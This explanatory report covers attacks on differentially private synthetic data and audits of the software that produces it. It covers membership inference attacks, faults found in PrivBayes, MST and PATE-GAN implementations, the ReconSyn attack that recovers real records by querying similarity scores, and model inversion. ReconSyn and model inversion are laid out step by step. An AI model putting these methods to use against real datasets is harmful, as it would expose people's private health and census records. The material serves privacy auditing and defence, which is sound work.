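Golob and colleagues ran the attack on US demographic records with 15 attributes, including age, state, ethnicity and income. Each trial used a real table of 1,000 people and 32 targets, half of whom were in the table, and the results are averages over 30 trials. The next table compares MAMA-MIA at ε = 10 with a version of TAPAS trained on 4,000 shadow tables.

| Generator | MAMA-MIA, AUC | MAMA-MIA, time | TAPAS, AUC | TAPAS, time |
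|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.614 | 14 minutes | 0.599 | 1.8 days |
| PrivBayes | 0.578 | 11 seconds | 0.565 | 6.4 hours |
| Private-GSD | 0.612 | 6 minutes | 0.498 | 8.9 days |

MAMA-MIA's AUC varied by about 0.1 from one trial to the next, which is roughly what chance would produce with only 32 targets. The averages have an error of about 0.02, so all three MAMA-MIA scores are clearly better than guessing. On MST and PrivBayes, MAMA-MIA is faster than TAPAS, but its lead in AUC is too small to show that it is more accurate.

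An AUC of 0.614 is a modest success for the attack. If the scores follow bell curves, the attack would guess correctly about 58% of the time when half the targets are members, far below the 99.995% maximum that ε = 10 allows.

Success rose steadily with the budget. The following scores come from a separate run of the experiment, in which Private-GSD had more time to run.

| ε | MST | PrivBayes | Private-GSD |
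|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1000 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

At ε = 1 the attack did little or no better than guessing. PrivBayes was the most exposed at ε = 1000, probably because it measures larger combinations of columns when it has a larger privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 it never gave a column more than one parent, but at ε = 1000 it gave many columns two, three or four. A column with four parents is measured as a combination of five values, which far fewer people share than a combination of two. The ranking of generators depends on the data, and on a table of California house prices Private-GSD was the most exposed of the three at ε = 1000, with an AUC of 0.80.

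Attribute attacks on the same kinds of generator stopped improving at about ε = 10. In their 2026 comparison, Golob and colleagues explain the difference by how much information each attack needs. A membership attack needs one yes-or-no answer per person, whereas an attribute attack needs relationships among many columns, and the generator keeps only some of those relationships. The noise figures for MST fit this explanation. An error of 5 in a count of 200 hardly changes a prediction, so an attribute attacker gains little when the error shrinks to 0.2. A membership attacker looks for differences of one person, which become visible only when the error is that small.

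### Larger tables

MAMA-MIA's success at ε = 10 generally fell as the real table grew from 100 people to more than 30,000, even though the synthetic data became more accurate. Golob and colleagues suggest this is because the targets made up a smaller share of the larger tables. A simpler explanation is that one person's record changes the ratio in the worked example less when the table is larger. In a table of 10,000 people, there would be about 20 smokers in their eighties without the target and 21 with him, so his record raises the ratio to only 1.05, compared with 1.5 in a table of 1,000.

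PrivBayes was an exception, and the attack did almost as well against it with 10,000 records as with 1,000. Golob and colleagues attribute this to its larger combinations, which can still describe only a few people in a table of that size. With MST, a large table gives some protection in addition to the noise, but no proof guarantees this protection, and it is weakest for people with unusual records.

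Synthetic data can also appear private only because it is inaccurate. At 10,000 records, Private-GSD needed five times its default number of rounds to produce accurate tables. With the default number, no attack did better than guessing, even at ε = 1000, because the tables did not resemble the real data closely enough to reveal anything.

### Whole households in the SNAKE contest

In 2023 the SNAKE contest asked teams to identify whole households instead of single people. According to *TAMIS* (2025), which repeated the contest's set-up 50 times to test newer attacks, the data came from US socio-demographic records published by the Economic Policy Institute. Each real table had 10,000 people. Teams received 100 households of at least five people, each either entirely in the table or entirely absent, and had to decide which 50 were in it.

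Golob and colleagues won the contest with MAMA-MIA. They scored each person in a household separately and averaged the results. The contest gave more weight to confident answers, and a score of 0.5 was equivalent to random guessing.

| ε | MST, winner | MST, second place | PrivBayes, winner | PrivBayes, second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
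| 100 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 1000 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

The winning scores at ε = 10 are well above those for single people, although the table was ten times as large. Averaging the scores of five household members helps because their errors partly cancel. If an attack on one person has an AUC of 0.60, averaging five independent scores of that quality would raise it to about 0.71. People who live together also share a state and often an ethnicity, so a household can add five to a count where one person would add one.

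These results are consistent with the guarantee, which weakens to 5ε for a household of five, but they show that the weaker guarantee has practical consequences. A publisher who finds that individuals are nearly undetectable at ε = 1 can't assume the same of families. The contest also included PATE-GAN, and no team did significantly better than guessing against it. Golob and colleagues point out that other researchers have struggled to get good data from the available versions of PATE-GAN, and poor data would leave an attacker little to work with.

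### Why simple distance tests find nothing

A quicker membership test measures how far the target's record is from the nearest synthetic row. A very close match suggests the generator copied the record. In 2026, Golob and colleagues ran this test on three datasets, along with a version that divides the distance by the distance to the nearest other real record. The second version scored 0.97 on cell suppression in the Adult data and about 0.80 on the diffusion model TabDDPM. On MST, PrivBayes, PrivSyn, MWEM-PGM and Private-GSD, both tests scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on every dataset and at every privacy budget.

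These generators do not normally copy rows, so a distance test has no copies to find. Adding the elderly smoker to the clinic's table raises the count of smokers in their eighties and the count of smokers in his postcode by one each. When MST builds the synthetic rows, it may put the extra smoker in his eighties in a different postcode and the extra smoker from his postcode in a different age band. His record has affected several rows, but none has to look like him. The nearest synthetic row is about as close to him as it would be to a similar man who never attended the clinic.

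A score of 0.5 on a distance test is poor evidence that a private generator is safe. MAMA-MIA scored 0.83 against MST at ε = 1000, while the distance tests scored about 0.5 at that budget. These scores are not exactly comparable, because the two experiments used different data and some of the distance tests used larger tables. But the distance tests also scored only 0.51 to 0.53 against MST on a health survey of 1,000 people, the same table size used to test MAMA-MIA.

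Papers that introduce new generators often report a related measure, the share of real records that lie closer to the synthetic table than to a reference table of other people's records. Ward and colleagues compared this measure with attack results across the synthetic tables in their Synth-MIA benchmark and found a correlation of only 0.23.

DOMIAS, which van Breugel and colleagues proposed in 2023, is more similar to MAMA-MIA. Both attacks divide how common a record is in the synthetic data by how common it is in auxiliary data, but DOMIAS estimates both from all the columns at once with a general-purpose method. It did not do significantly better than guessing when tested against the private generators on tables of 1,000 people from the demographic data. With 15 columns and 1,000 rows, these estimates are too rough to show the effect of one person.

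### Membership and attribute attacks flag different people

Golob and colleagues also turned an attribute attack into a membership attack. They used a random forest to predict each person's hidden columns from the known ones and measured how well it did, on the theory that a generator preserves its own training records more faithfully than other records. The attack ranked the generators in almost the same order as the distance tests. It scored 0.62 on TabDDPM in the Adult data and about 0.5 on MST.

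The two methods often disagreed about individuals. Of the 10,000 people in TabDDPM's training data, 3,269 were in the more suspicious half according to one method and the less suspicious half according to the other. If the two rankings had been unrelated, the methods would have disagreed in this way about roughly 5,000 people.

People flagged only by the distance test were mostly typical in their quasi-identifiers but had rare hidden values, and the synthetic table contained a near copy of their record. People flagged only by the attribute attack were more often outliers (about 19%, against 10% of everyone), and more often women or members of racial minorities. Their hidden values were common, and the synthetic table contained no exact copy of their records. Distance tests find rows that the generator copied, while the attribute attack finds unusual people whose details the generator modelled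 closely.

TabDDPM has no privacy guarantee, so the figure of 3,269 does not apply to private generators. Both methods scored about 0.5 on MST, so their rankings of its training records were close to random. The advice to run both kinds of attack still applies, because a clean result from one is little evidence that the other would find no one.

### Attacks that don't need to know the generator

MAMA-MIA and TAPAS require the attacker to know which generator the publisher used. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) introduced Gen-LRA, an attack that needs only the synthetic table and auxiliary data. It fits a smooth curve of how common each kind of record is in the auxiliary data, then adds the target and fits the curve again. If adding the target makes the ten synthetic rows nearest to it look noticeably more likely, the target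 was probably in the real table. DOMIAS checks only whether synthetic rows are unusually dense at the target's exact position, whereas Gen-LRA can also detect a record that the generator has blurred into several nearby rows.

Gen-LRA was the best of nine attacks on 39% of 1,525 synthetic tables, more than twice as often as any other attack, but its average AUC on the 100 most exposed tables was only 0.59. RealTabFormer, a language-model generator that often reproduces training records almost exactly, produced 42 of those 100 tables.

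The only private generator in that test was PATE-GAN at ε = 1. It had the lowest average attack AUC of the nine generators, about 0.52, but its tables were also the least useful. Classifiers trained on them scored an AUC of only about 0.59. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much AIM or MST would expose, since they preserve far more at the same ε.

The Synth-MIA toolkit runs 13 attacks of this kind and reports the most successful one for each table. Ward and colleagues applied it to 48 datasets, and PATE-GAN was again the only private generator. At ε = 1, the average AUC of attacks against PATE-GAN was 0.536, the lowest among the nine generators. That average would exceed 0.5 even if the tables revealed nothing, because the toolkit picks the best attack after seeing which answers were right.

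On the ten datasets where the attacks did best, the average for PATE-GAN at ε = 1 was 0.628, and the attacks ranked 19% of members above every outsider. Ward and colleagues conclude that a private generator can still fail in the worst case. The 19% is hard to reconcile with ε = 1, which limits the share of members flagged to about 2.7 times the share of outsiders flagged. Flagging 19% of members should therefore mean flagging at least 7% of outsiders in the long run, but these attacks flagged none.

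Selection may be part of the explanation. After the benchmark splits a table of 500 records, only 50 outsiders are left to test, and an attack with a 7% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms among 50 people about one time in 40. The benchmark tried 13 attacks on 48 datasets and then picked the ten worst cases, so there were many chances for this to happen by luck. All five runs on a dataset also used the same members and outsiders, so a chance difference between the two groups would recur in every run. The other possibility is that the software did not provide the stated ε, which a code audit could check.

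### Diffusion models and linked tables

The MIDST contest, held at the SaTML conference in 2025, tested membership attacks on synthetic tables from diffusion models. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that attacks developed for image diffusion models did not work on tables. Such attacks typically add noise to a record and measure how well the model removes it, which a model tends to do better for records it was trained on. The winning team found that the choice of starting noise strongly affected the attack's success. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) presents the contest as a test of the privacy limits of diffusion models. The contest has little bearing on differential privacy, because its generators were not differentially private.

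Part of the contest used several linked tables, such as one for customers and another for their transactions. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, note that the best attacks used only the main table. Their attack, MT-MIA, uses all of a person's linked rows. It trains a neural network on the synthetic tables to compress each customer and their transactions into a short list of numbers, then measures how close the target's list is to the nearest synthetic one.

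In the first, artificial example, every customer in the real data has 100 transactions and every outsider has one, while the customers' other details follow the same pattern in both groups. Attacks using only the customer table do no better than chance, but MT-MIA reached an AUC of 0.999. On real census data from California, the best single-table attack on a generator called RelDiff could not identify any members without also flagging outsiders. MT-MIA identified 15% of members, or about 150 people out of 1,000. On ClavaDDPM, the contest's generator, it identified 7%.

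None of the generators in that study was differentially private. A differentially private one would not necessarily solve the problem, because its guarantee might cover only single transactions. In that case, ε = 1 for each transaction would become ε = 100 for a customer who made 100 of them.

### How much the attacker has to know

The attacks differ most in what they require beyond the synthetic table and the target's record.

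| Attack | What else the attacker needs | Private generators in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest row | Nothing | MST, PrivBayes, PrivSyn, MWEM-PGM, Private-GSD, PATE-GAN |
| DOMIAS | Auxiliary data | MST, PrivBayes, Private-GSD, PATE-GAN |
| Gen-LRA | Auxiliary data | PATE-GAN |
| TAPAS | Auxiliary data, the generator and its settings, hundreds of full runs | MST, PrivBayes, Private-GSD |
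| MAMA-MIA | Auxiliary data, the generator and its settings, about 50 partial runs | MST, PrivBayes, Private-GSD |
| MT-MIA | The layout of the linked tables | None |

Auxiliary data is easy to find for some tables and hard for others. An attacker on a census table might use an older survey, but few attackers on a hospital's table would have another hospital's complete patient database. The auxiliary data doesn't have to include the people in the real table. When Golob and colleagues removed those people from the auxiliary data, the MAMA-MIA attack did about as well, as long as the remaining records came from the same population.

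Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the attacker knows the generator. Ward and colleagues argue that a publisher can defeat such attacks by not naming the generator. Golob and colleagues assume the attacker does know it, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. In their own experiments, however, secrecy did help. When they used the version of MAMA-MIA built for one generator on tables from another, its AUC at ε = 10 fell from about 0.6 to between 0.50 and 0.55.

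Keeping the generator secret is weak protection. Analysts need to know how a generator adds noise to judge the errors in their results, and a publisher who advertises a value of ε will often name the method too. An attacker who doesn't know the generator can also run a version of the attack for each of the few popular ones. Ward and colleagues accept that checking a differential privacy guarantee requires the strongest attacks available, even if the attacker is unrealistic. A publisher can keep the generator's name private as an extra precaution, but should choose ε assuming the attacker knows it.

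## Audits of software that claims the guarantee

A proof of differential privacy covers an algorithm, but the program a publisher runs can depart from that algorithm in ways that remove the protection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes an early case in which researchers reviewed published versions of the sparse vector technique, a standard component of differentially private software, and found that most were not differentially private. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 faults that affected the guarantee. Such a fault could explain why attacks on PATE-GAN tables at ε = 1 flagged 19% of the people in the training data and no one outside it.

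### Turning an attack's errors into a measured ε

An audit uses the limit on membership inference in reverse. If an attack makes fewer errors than the claimed ε allows, the true ε must be larger. The auditor picks two tables that differ in one record and runs the software many times on each. An attack then guesses which table produced each output. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, the limits rearrange to

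ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ) / α) and ε ≥ ln((1 − α − δ) / β).

The auditor takes the larger result. To allow for chance, the auditor replaces α and β with the highest values that fit the results at 95% confidence.

Suppose a clinic's software claims ε = 1, and an auditor runs it 1,000 times with a certain patient's record and 1,000 times without it. The attack labels 400 runs in the first group and 20 in the second as including her, so β is 60% and α is 2%. The cautious values are 63.1% and 3.1%. With a negligible δ, the first formula gives ln(0.369 / 0.031), or about 2.5, and the second gives about 0.4. The measured ε is the larger result, 2.5, so the software does not deliver ε = 1. The same result would be consistent with a claim of ε = 4.

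The number of runs limits what an audit can measure. In this example, even a perfect attack would have cautious error rates of about 0.4%, so the measured ε would be 5.6 even if the software published the real table unchanged. Auditors can measure a higher ε when all the noise is Gaussian, because they can then use the exact trade-off between false alarms and misses. They estimate how many standard deviations separate the two bell curves. In the example, the estimate is about 1.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 7 at δ = 0.00001. This method does not work for PrivBayes, which uses Laplace noise.

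### Six programs for PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited two programs for each of three generators: PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a GAN that trains on noisy gradients. They fitted 10,000 models for each experiment and tested attackers with three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees the synthetic table and knows the algorithm. A white-box attacker also sees the trained model, including MST's noisy counts. An active attacker can also replace the target's gradient during training with one that is easy to detect. At every level the attacker knows all the other records and chooses the target, conditions the guarantee is meant to cover.

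The first test used black-box attacks on tables of 1,000 ordinary records, with claimed privacy budgets of 1 and 4. Four of the six programs leaked far more than they claimed in every setting, because they read details such as the list of categories in each column directly from the real table. The best attack, TAPAS's row-counting attack, detected this fault in all 16 tests. An attack based on the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic row detected it in only seven and did about as well as guessing in the other nine, where the counting attack had an AUC of at least 0.95.

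Annamalai and colleagues then looked for other faults. They used tables of only a few records, built so that the category lists were the same with and without the target. The next table gives the measured ε for a claimed ε of 4.

| Program | Attacker sees only the synthetic table | Attacker has more access |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.35 |
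| MST (NIST competition entry) | 0 | 2.06 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0 | 3.22 |
| DPWGAN (NIST competition entry) | 0 | 2.88 (active) |

DataSynthesizer's 4.62 exceeds the claimed value by more than chance would explain, probably because of other unprotected preprocessing. The zeros do not show that the programs are safe, since a better-informed attacker measured between 2 and 3.2 on the same programs.

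The sixth program, Synthcity's DPWGAN, reused a fixed random seed, so its noise was the same on every run and in principle anyone with the code could reproduce it. An older version of DataSynthesizer added too little noise. The audit measured an ε of 2.03 when the claimed value was 1, and 3.92 when it was 2. At a claimed ε of 10, the audit did not detect the fault because the true ε was too large to measure with that number of runs.

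The DPWGAN competition entry had passed an expert review, and most of the audit found nothing wrong with it. But when the auditors set the batch size to one record and the claimed ε to 0.1, they measured an ε of 35.8. At small privacy budgets, the program used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training, so adding one person changed how long it trained. The white-box attacks missed the fault because they examined the network that judges rows, while the fault mainly affected the network that generates them.

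### PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN's protection depends on giving each teacher network a separate part of the real table, so that one person's record can influence only one vote. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited six public versions, three of them by members of the team that invented the method. For all six, the audit measured an ε well above the claimed value of 1, even though the attacker saw only synthetic tables. This was true both for an artificial table of four identical records and for a real table of 858 patients screened for cervical cancer. With 400 test runs of each kind, the highest ε the audit could have measured was about 4.7.

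The team then read the code and found 19 privacy faults. Two versions had no teachers, only one network that saw every record. Two others divided the data among the teachers wrongly. In one, every teacher eventually saw the whole table, and in the other, an indexing mistake gave them all the same part. One programmer had typed Python's exclusive-or operator (`^`) where the formula needed a power.

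The original version also copied the exact number of positive and negative cases from the real table, a leak that made the method look more useful. When Ganev and colleagues withheld those counts, classifiers trained on its synthetic credit-card records did no better than chance at detecting fraud, with an AUC of 0.50. With the counts, the AUC was 0.876, close to the 0.874 that the inventors had published.

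The two versions closest to the published algorithm, from Borealis AI and SmartNoise, also leaked too much. Both divided the data correctly, and both mistakenly overstated the privacy budget they had used, which should have reduced the leakage. Ganev and colleagues suggest the cause may be PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis, which leaves out a condition that the earlier PATE method requires.

### What the developers fixed

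The auditors reported every fault to the developers. The table gives the last status they published.

| Program | Fault | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | Reads column details from real data; other preprocessing | Unchanged, May 2024 |
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | Reads column details from real data | Warns users, May 2024 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | Reads column details from real data | Unchanged, May 2024 |
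| DPWGAN (Synthcity) | Reads column details from real data; fixed seed | Both still present, May 2024 |
| DPWGAN (NIST competition entry) | Stops training according to the record count | Unchanged, May 2024 |
| PATE-GAN (six versions) | 19 faults | None fixed, February 2025 |

Some of these packages may have changed since, so a publisher should test the exact version it plans to use. Cebere and colleagues looked for faults in several libraries in 2026, including Synthcity and SmartNoise, whose packages each had more than 4,500 downloads a month when Ganev and colleagues checked.

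### Column ranges, categories and repeated releases

The most common fault these audits find is that the software reads the range of each numeric column from the real table. Generators such as MST need numbers sorted into bands, so the software must know the lowest and highest value in each column. Suppose the oldest patient at a clinic is 103 and the next oldest is 94. With the range taken from the real table, the synthetic ages can run up to 103 when the oldest patient's record is included and stop at 94 when it is not. A synthetic age above 94 therefore reveals that her record was included, at any ε. In the same way, a list of diagnoses taken from the real table exposes the only person with a rare disease.

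Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested a membership attack on synthetic versions of a table of 4,898 wines. The wine they targeted had values in two columns far above those of any other. They ran PrivBayes and MST at ε = 1 and used a further ε = 1 to prepare the columns. The attack was almost always right when the software read the column ranges from the real table. It did no better than guessing in all but one case when the ranges came from outside or from a noisy estimate.

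The noisy estimate counts how many values fall into wide bands whose edges are powers of two, adds noise to the counts, and sets the range by the outermost bands that clearly contain records. One extreme value adds only one to a count, so it rarely changes the range.

This test used the attack that Stadler and colleagues had used on outliers, which relies on simple summaries such as each column's maximum. Against a target inside the normal range, its performance stayed close to guessing even at ε = 1000. Some of the exposure that earlier studies attributed to private generators may therefore have come from the column ranges. However, generators can still expose people at large budgets, since MAMA-MIA detected training-data members from MST tables at ε = 1000.

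In a larger study, *The Importance of Being Discrete*, Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) trained about 200,000 generators. They found that estimating the ranges with noise cut the attack's success from 100% to about 50% and made the synthetic data only about 4% less useful on average. Choosing better bands than the usual 20 equal ones improved usefulness by between 9% and 44%, depending on the generator. A publisher with a public codebook, as census offices have, can take the ranges from it without using any of the privacy budget.

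Privacy accounting can also omit other outputs. PATE-GAN calculates its final ε from the real data, so that number needs noise too, but its designers publish it exactly. The accounting can also miss repeated releases, whose budgets add up. If a clinic runs a generator every month and the program restarts its count each time, the program will report ε = 1 twelve times in a year, but a patient whose record is in the data throughout has a guarantee of only ε = 12.

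### Why a low reading proves little

A measured ε clearly above the claimed value is strong evidence of a fault. A low measurement may mean that the software is sound, but it may also mean that the attack was weak, there were too few runs, or the fault appears only with other settings.

Earlier audits of MST at ε = 1 had measured no privacy leakage, which would be implausibly good. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) traced these results to an unstable rule for choosing the score above which the attack says a record was in the data. The rule set that score so low that false alarms swamped the result. Using a steadier rule, they compared 5,000 runs on ten identical records with 5,000 runs that added one record different in every column. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the software's noise should make the two cases no easier to tell apart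 than two bell curves 0.45 standard deviations apart, and the audit measured a separation of at least 0.43. At 0.45, the best possible attacker is right 59% of the time.

The match is nearly as close as an audit can give, but the audit covered only part of the software. Ganev and colleagues switched off the merging of rare values and fixed the marginals in advance, so the test left out the step in which MST and AIM choose marginals from the real data. They also tested a package, dpmm, that Ganev had helped to write. In October, *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reported an equally close audit of a version of AIM that includes the choice of marginals.

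These audits treat the program as a whole, so they can show that it leaks but not where. Cebere and colleagues built a tool that checks the program's internal steps. It runs the program on one table and records every noisy result, then runs it on a neighbouring table but substitutes the recorded results for the new ones. Everything the program calculates from them should be identical in both runs. If the age bands differ, for example, the program must have taken them from the real table. The tool also measures how much one record changes each quantity before the noise is added, and compares this with the change the programmer assumed when setting the noise. This takes much less computation than thousands of full runs, but a clean result still covers only the tables the auditor tried.

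Outsiders usually can't rerun the generator, since they have one published table and no access to the original data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) develops an audit for this situation that uses the synthetic data and works with any generator.

### Similarity scores and the ReconSyn attack

Many vendors offer a different kind of reassurance, a score for how close the synthetic rows are to real ones. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes the distance to the closest real record as one of the most popular measures in industry and research. Vendors also report the share of synthetic rows that exactly match a real one. They compare these scores with the scores of real records kept out of training, and pass the synthetic table if its rows are no closer to the training data than those records are. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, listed twelve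 vendors that used similarity scores or filters, five of which did not offer differential privacy. At the time, Ganev worked for Hazy, one of the twelve.

The tests are easy to fool because they are based on averages or the closest 5% of rows. A table that contains every outlier in the real data, each changed imperceptibly, will pass if it also contains enough copies of one harmless row.

The scores can also leak. An attacker who can submit tables for scoring can note the number of exact matches, add one person's record and submit the table again. If the number rises, that person was in the real data. This worked every time in the tests and took less than a second. ReconSyn extends the idea to people the attacker knows nothing about. It needs only the ability to generate rows from one trained generator and to have tables scored:

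1. Generate a large synthetic sample, sort it into clusters and keep the smallest clusters, where unusual people are likely to be.
2. Generate many more tables and collect the rows that fall in those clusters.
3. Submit each row together with, say, 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known. The score for the whole table then reveals the distance for the one new row.
4. Keep any row at distance zero, because it is an exact copy of a real record.
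5. Repair the near misses one column at a time.

Suppose a synthetic row describes a man in his eighties from postcode 4420 with a rare lung disease, and it differs from the nearest real record in one column. The attacker changes the age and the distance rises to two, so the age was right. Changing the postcode to 4430 leaves the distance at one, so the postcode was wrong. The attacker tries other postcodes until the distance falls to zero at 4410, which means the row now matches a real patient's record.

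In tests on several datasets, ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers from five generators trained without privacy noise, with no false matches. Ganev and De Cristofaro then trained four of the generators with differential privacy, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, on a reduced version of the Adult census data. The attack still recovered more than 95% of the outliers. It also recovered about 79% of all the real records when the "generator" only picked values at random from each column. The leak came from the scores, which are calculated exactly from the real table, so the generator's guarantee does not cover them.

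The reduced census table is easy to attack because it allows only about 100,000 different rows, and the team did not repeat the private test on larger tables. A single published score is also much less dangerous than a scoring service. With one query, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the reduced table, where most of its guesses were wrong, and none in the other datasets.

Adding noise to the scores would use up privacy budget with every new table, so a vendor could no longer promise unlimited data. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" would still let a patient attacker find approximate matches. Ganev and De Cristofaro warned two vendors before publishing. One stopped offering its similarity filters alongside private training, and the other added differential privacy but kept the scores.

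Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) viewed such measures more favourably in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. Several of the researchers work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data and appears on the list of twelve. They planted known risks in synthetic tables, for example by copying in a set share of real records, and found that most measures rose with the risk. This is compatible with ReconSyn, because a score can be good at detecting copied rows and still reveal whose rows they are. A publisher can use such a score internally to catch a generator that copies people's records. But if the score determines whether the table is published, that decision depends on the real data and isn't covered by the stated ε.

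## Whether models trained on private synthetic data are safe to release

Organisations often want a synthetic table mainly to train a predictive model on it, and some would publish only the model. Suppose the clinic uses its synthetic table to train a program that predicts lung disease from age, sex, postcode and smoking, and puts the program online. The clinic could make three claims about it, and each needs its own evidence:

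- The model does not expose the patients whose records the clinic used.
- The model does not help anyone guess private facts about people in general.
- The model is accurate enough to use.

Differential privacy supports only the claim about the patients whose records the clinic used.

### What the model inherits, and what breaks the guarantee

A model trained only on the synthetic table is post-processed output, so it has the same ε and δ guarantee as the table. This holds for any kind of model and any number of models trained on the same table, even against an attacker who has the models' weights. If the table's ε is large, that guarantee is weak.

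The guarantee no longer covers the release if any later step uses the real table, and ordinary model development has many such steps.

| What the clinic does | Why the table's ε no longer covers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trains 50 versions and keeps the one that does best on the real table | The choice depends on real records | Compare versions on synthetic rows held back from training, or add noise to the scores |
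| Rescales columns or fills gaps using real averages | Exact statistics enter the model | Calculate the averages from the synthetic table |
| Labels the synthetic rows with a model trained on the real table | The labels carry over whatever that model memorized | Use the labels that the generator produced |
| Finishes training on a few hundred real records | The model learns directly from those people | Use DP-SGD for this step and add its ε |
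| Generates a new table and trains a new model every month | Each new table uses more privacy budget | Keep training on the same table |
| Publishes exact marginals or a confusion matrix from the real table | These are separate releases without noise | Add noise and count its ε |

Developers often publish a confusion matrix, which counts how often a model's predictions match the truth, to show how good the model is. The clinic's would have four cells, for sick and healthy patients whom the model predicts to be sick or healthy. Suppose the clinic publishes an exact matrix for its 1,000 patients, and an attacker knows the records of 999 of them. The attacker runs the public model on those 999 and builds the same matrix. One of the clinic's cells will be higher by one, and that cell shows whether the remaining patient is sick. The matrix would reveal this even if the model had a very small ε.

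### How model inversion works

A landlord who types a tenant's details into the clinic's model gets a prediction about her health. Model inversion works in the opposite direction: the attacker already knows the outcome and uses the model to guess one of the inputs. Suppose an employer knows that a worker has lung disease, knows his age, sex and postcode, and wants to find out whether he smokes. The employer takes these steps:

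1. Write one version of the worker's record for each possible value, here "smoker" and "non-smoker".
2. Enter each version into the model and note the prediction.
3. Compare the predictions with the known outcome. If only one version produces "lung disease", guess the value in that version.
4. If both versions produce it, or neither does, use other information to decide.

*Exploring Privacy-Preserving Techniques on Synthetic Data as a Defense Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Slokom, de Wolf and Larson, 2023) compares three versions of the attack, which differ mainly in the extra information they use. The first uses the confidence scores that many models return with their predictions. If several candidate values give the right outcome, the attacker picks the one with the highest confidence, and if none does, the one with the lowest. The second uses the predictions without confidence scores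 and falls back on the published marginals. The third combines the predictions with the marginals and a confusion matrix.

In the employer's case, suppose the model predicts "lung disease" for the smoker version and "healthy" for the other. The confusion matrix shows that the model is right for 90% of sick patients, and the marginal shows that 20% of patients smoke. The score for "smoker" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the score for "non-smoker" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the employer guesses that the worker smokes. If the model recognised only 70% of sick patients, the scores would be 0.14 and 0.24, and the employer would guess that the worker does not smoke. The attack therefore works better when the model is accurate and the attacker knows how accurate it is.

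In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues published a case study of models that set doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. According to Slokom and colleagues, the study showed that someone could learn genetic information about individuals just by querying a prediction model.

The objection to calling this inversion attack a privacy breach is that the right dose of warfarin depends on a patient's genes. A model that has learned this relationship helps an attacker guess the genes of any patient whose dose and medical background they know, including patients who were never in the study. That is population inference, which differential privacy does not aim to prevent. But inversion can also expose a participant's own record if the model has memorized its training rows, because such a model may return the right outcome only for the exact combination of values it saw. To tell the two cases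 apart, a tester also has to run the attack on people outside the training data.

### A Dutch model that predicts who will move house

Slokom and colleagues, two of whom worked at Statistics Netherlands, studied an attack on a model that predicts whether someone will move house within two years. A statistical office might use such a model in place of a survey question and want to publish it so that outsiders can check it. The model was a random forest trained on the 2013 records of 76,904 people. The attacker knew whether each target had moved and all their other details except gender, age and income.

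The researchers attacked three groups of 2,904 people. The first contained people from the training data, with the details the model had seen. The second contained people from the training data with their details from 2015, some of which had changed. The third contained people who were new to the country in 2015 and so could not have been in the training data. The table gives the precision of the strongest attack, which used the confusion matrix. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses of a given value that are right.

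| Training data and targets | Gender | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the marginals, without the model | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Real data, people in the training data | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Real data, people in the training data, 2015 details | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Real data, newcomers | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic data, people in the training data | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
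| Synthetic data, newcomers | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The model trained on real data clearly exposed the people in it. Newcomers differ from established residents in many ways, so they are an imperfect control group. But the attack also lost most of its power against people from the training data when the attacker had their newer 2015 details, some of which no longer matched the records the model had seen. A general pattern linking income to moving house would still have held after small changes in a person's record, so the attack was probably exploiting rows the forest had memorized.

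Training on a synthetic table from Synthpop, which has no privacy guarantee, removed most of this advantage. Income was the exception, with a precision of 0.35 compared with 0.20 for guessing from the marginals. Slokom and colleagues also altered gender, age and income in the synthetic table before training. Swapping values between rows cut the precision for income to 0.08, and randomly changing some values cut it to 0.16. Neither method helped consistently. On the 2015 details, swapping raised the precision for income slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31.

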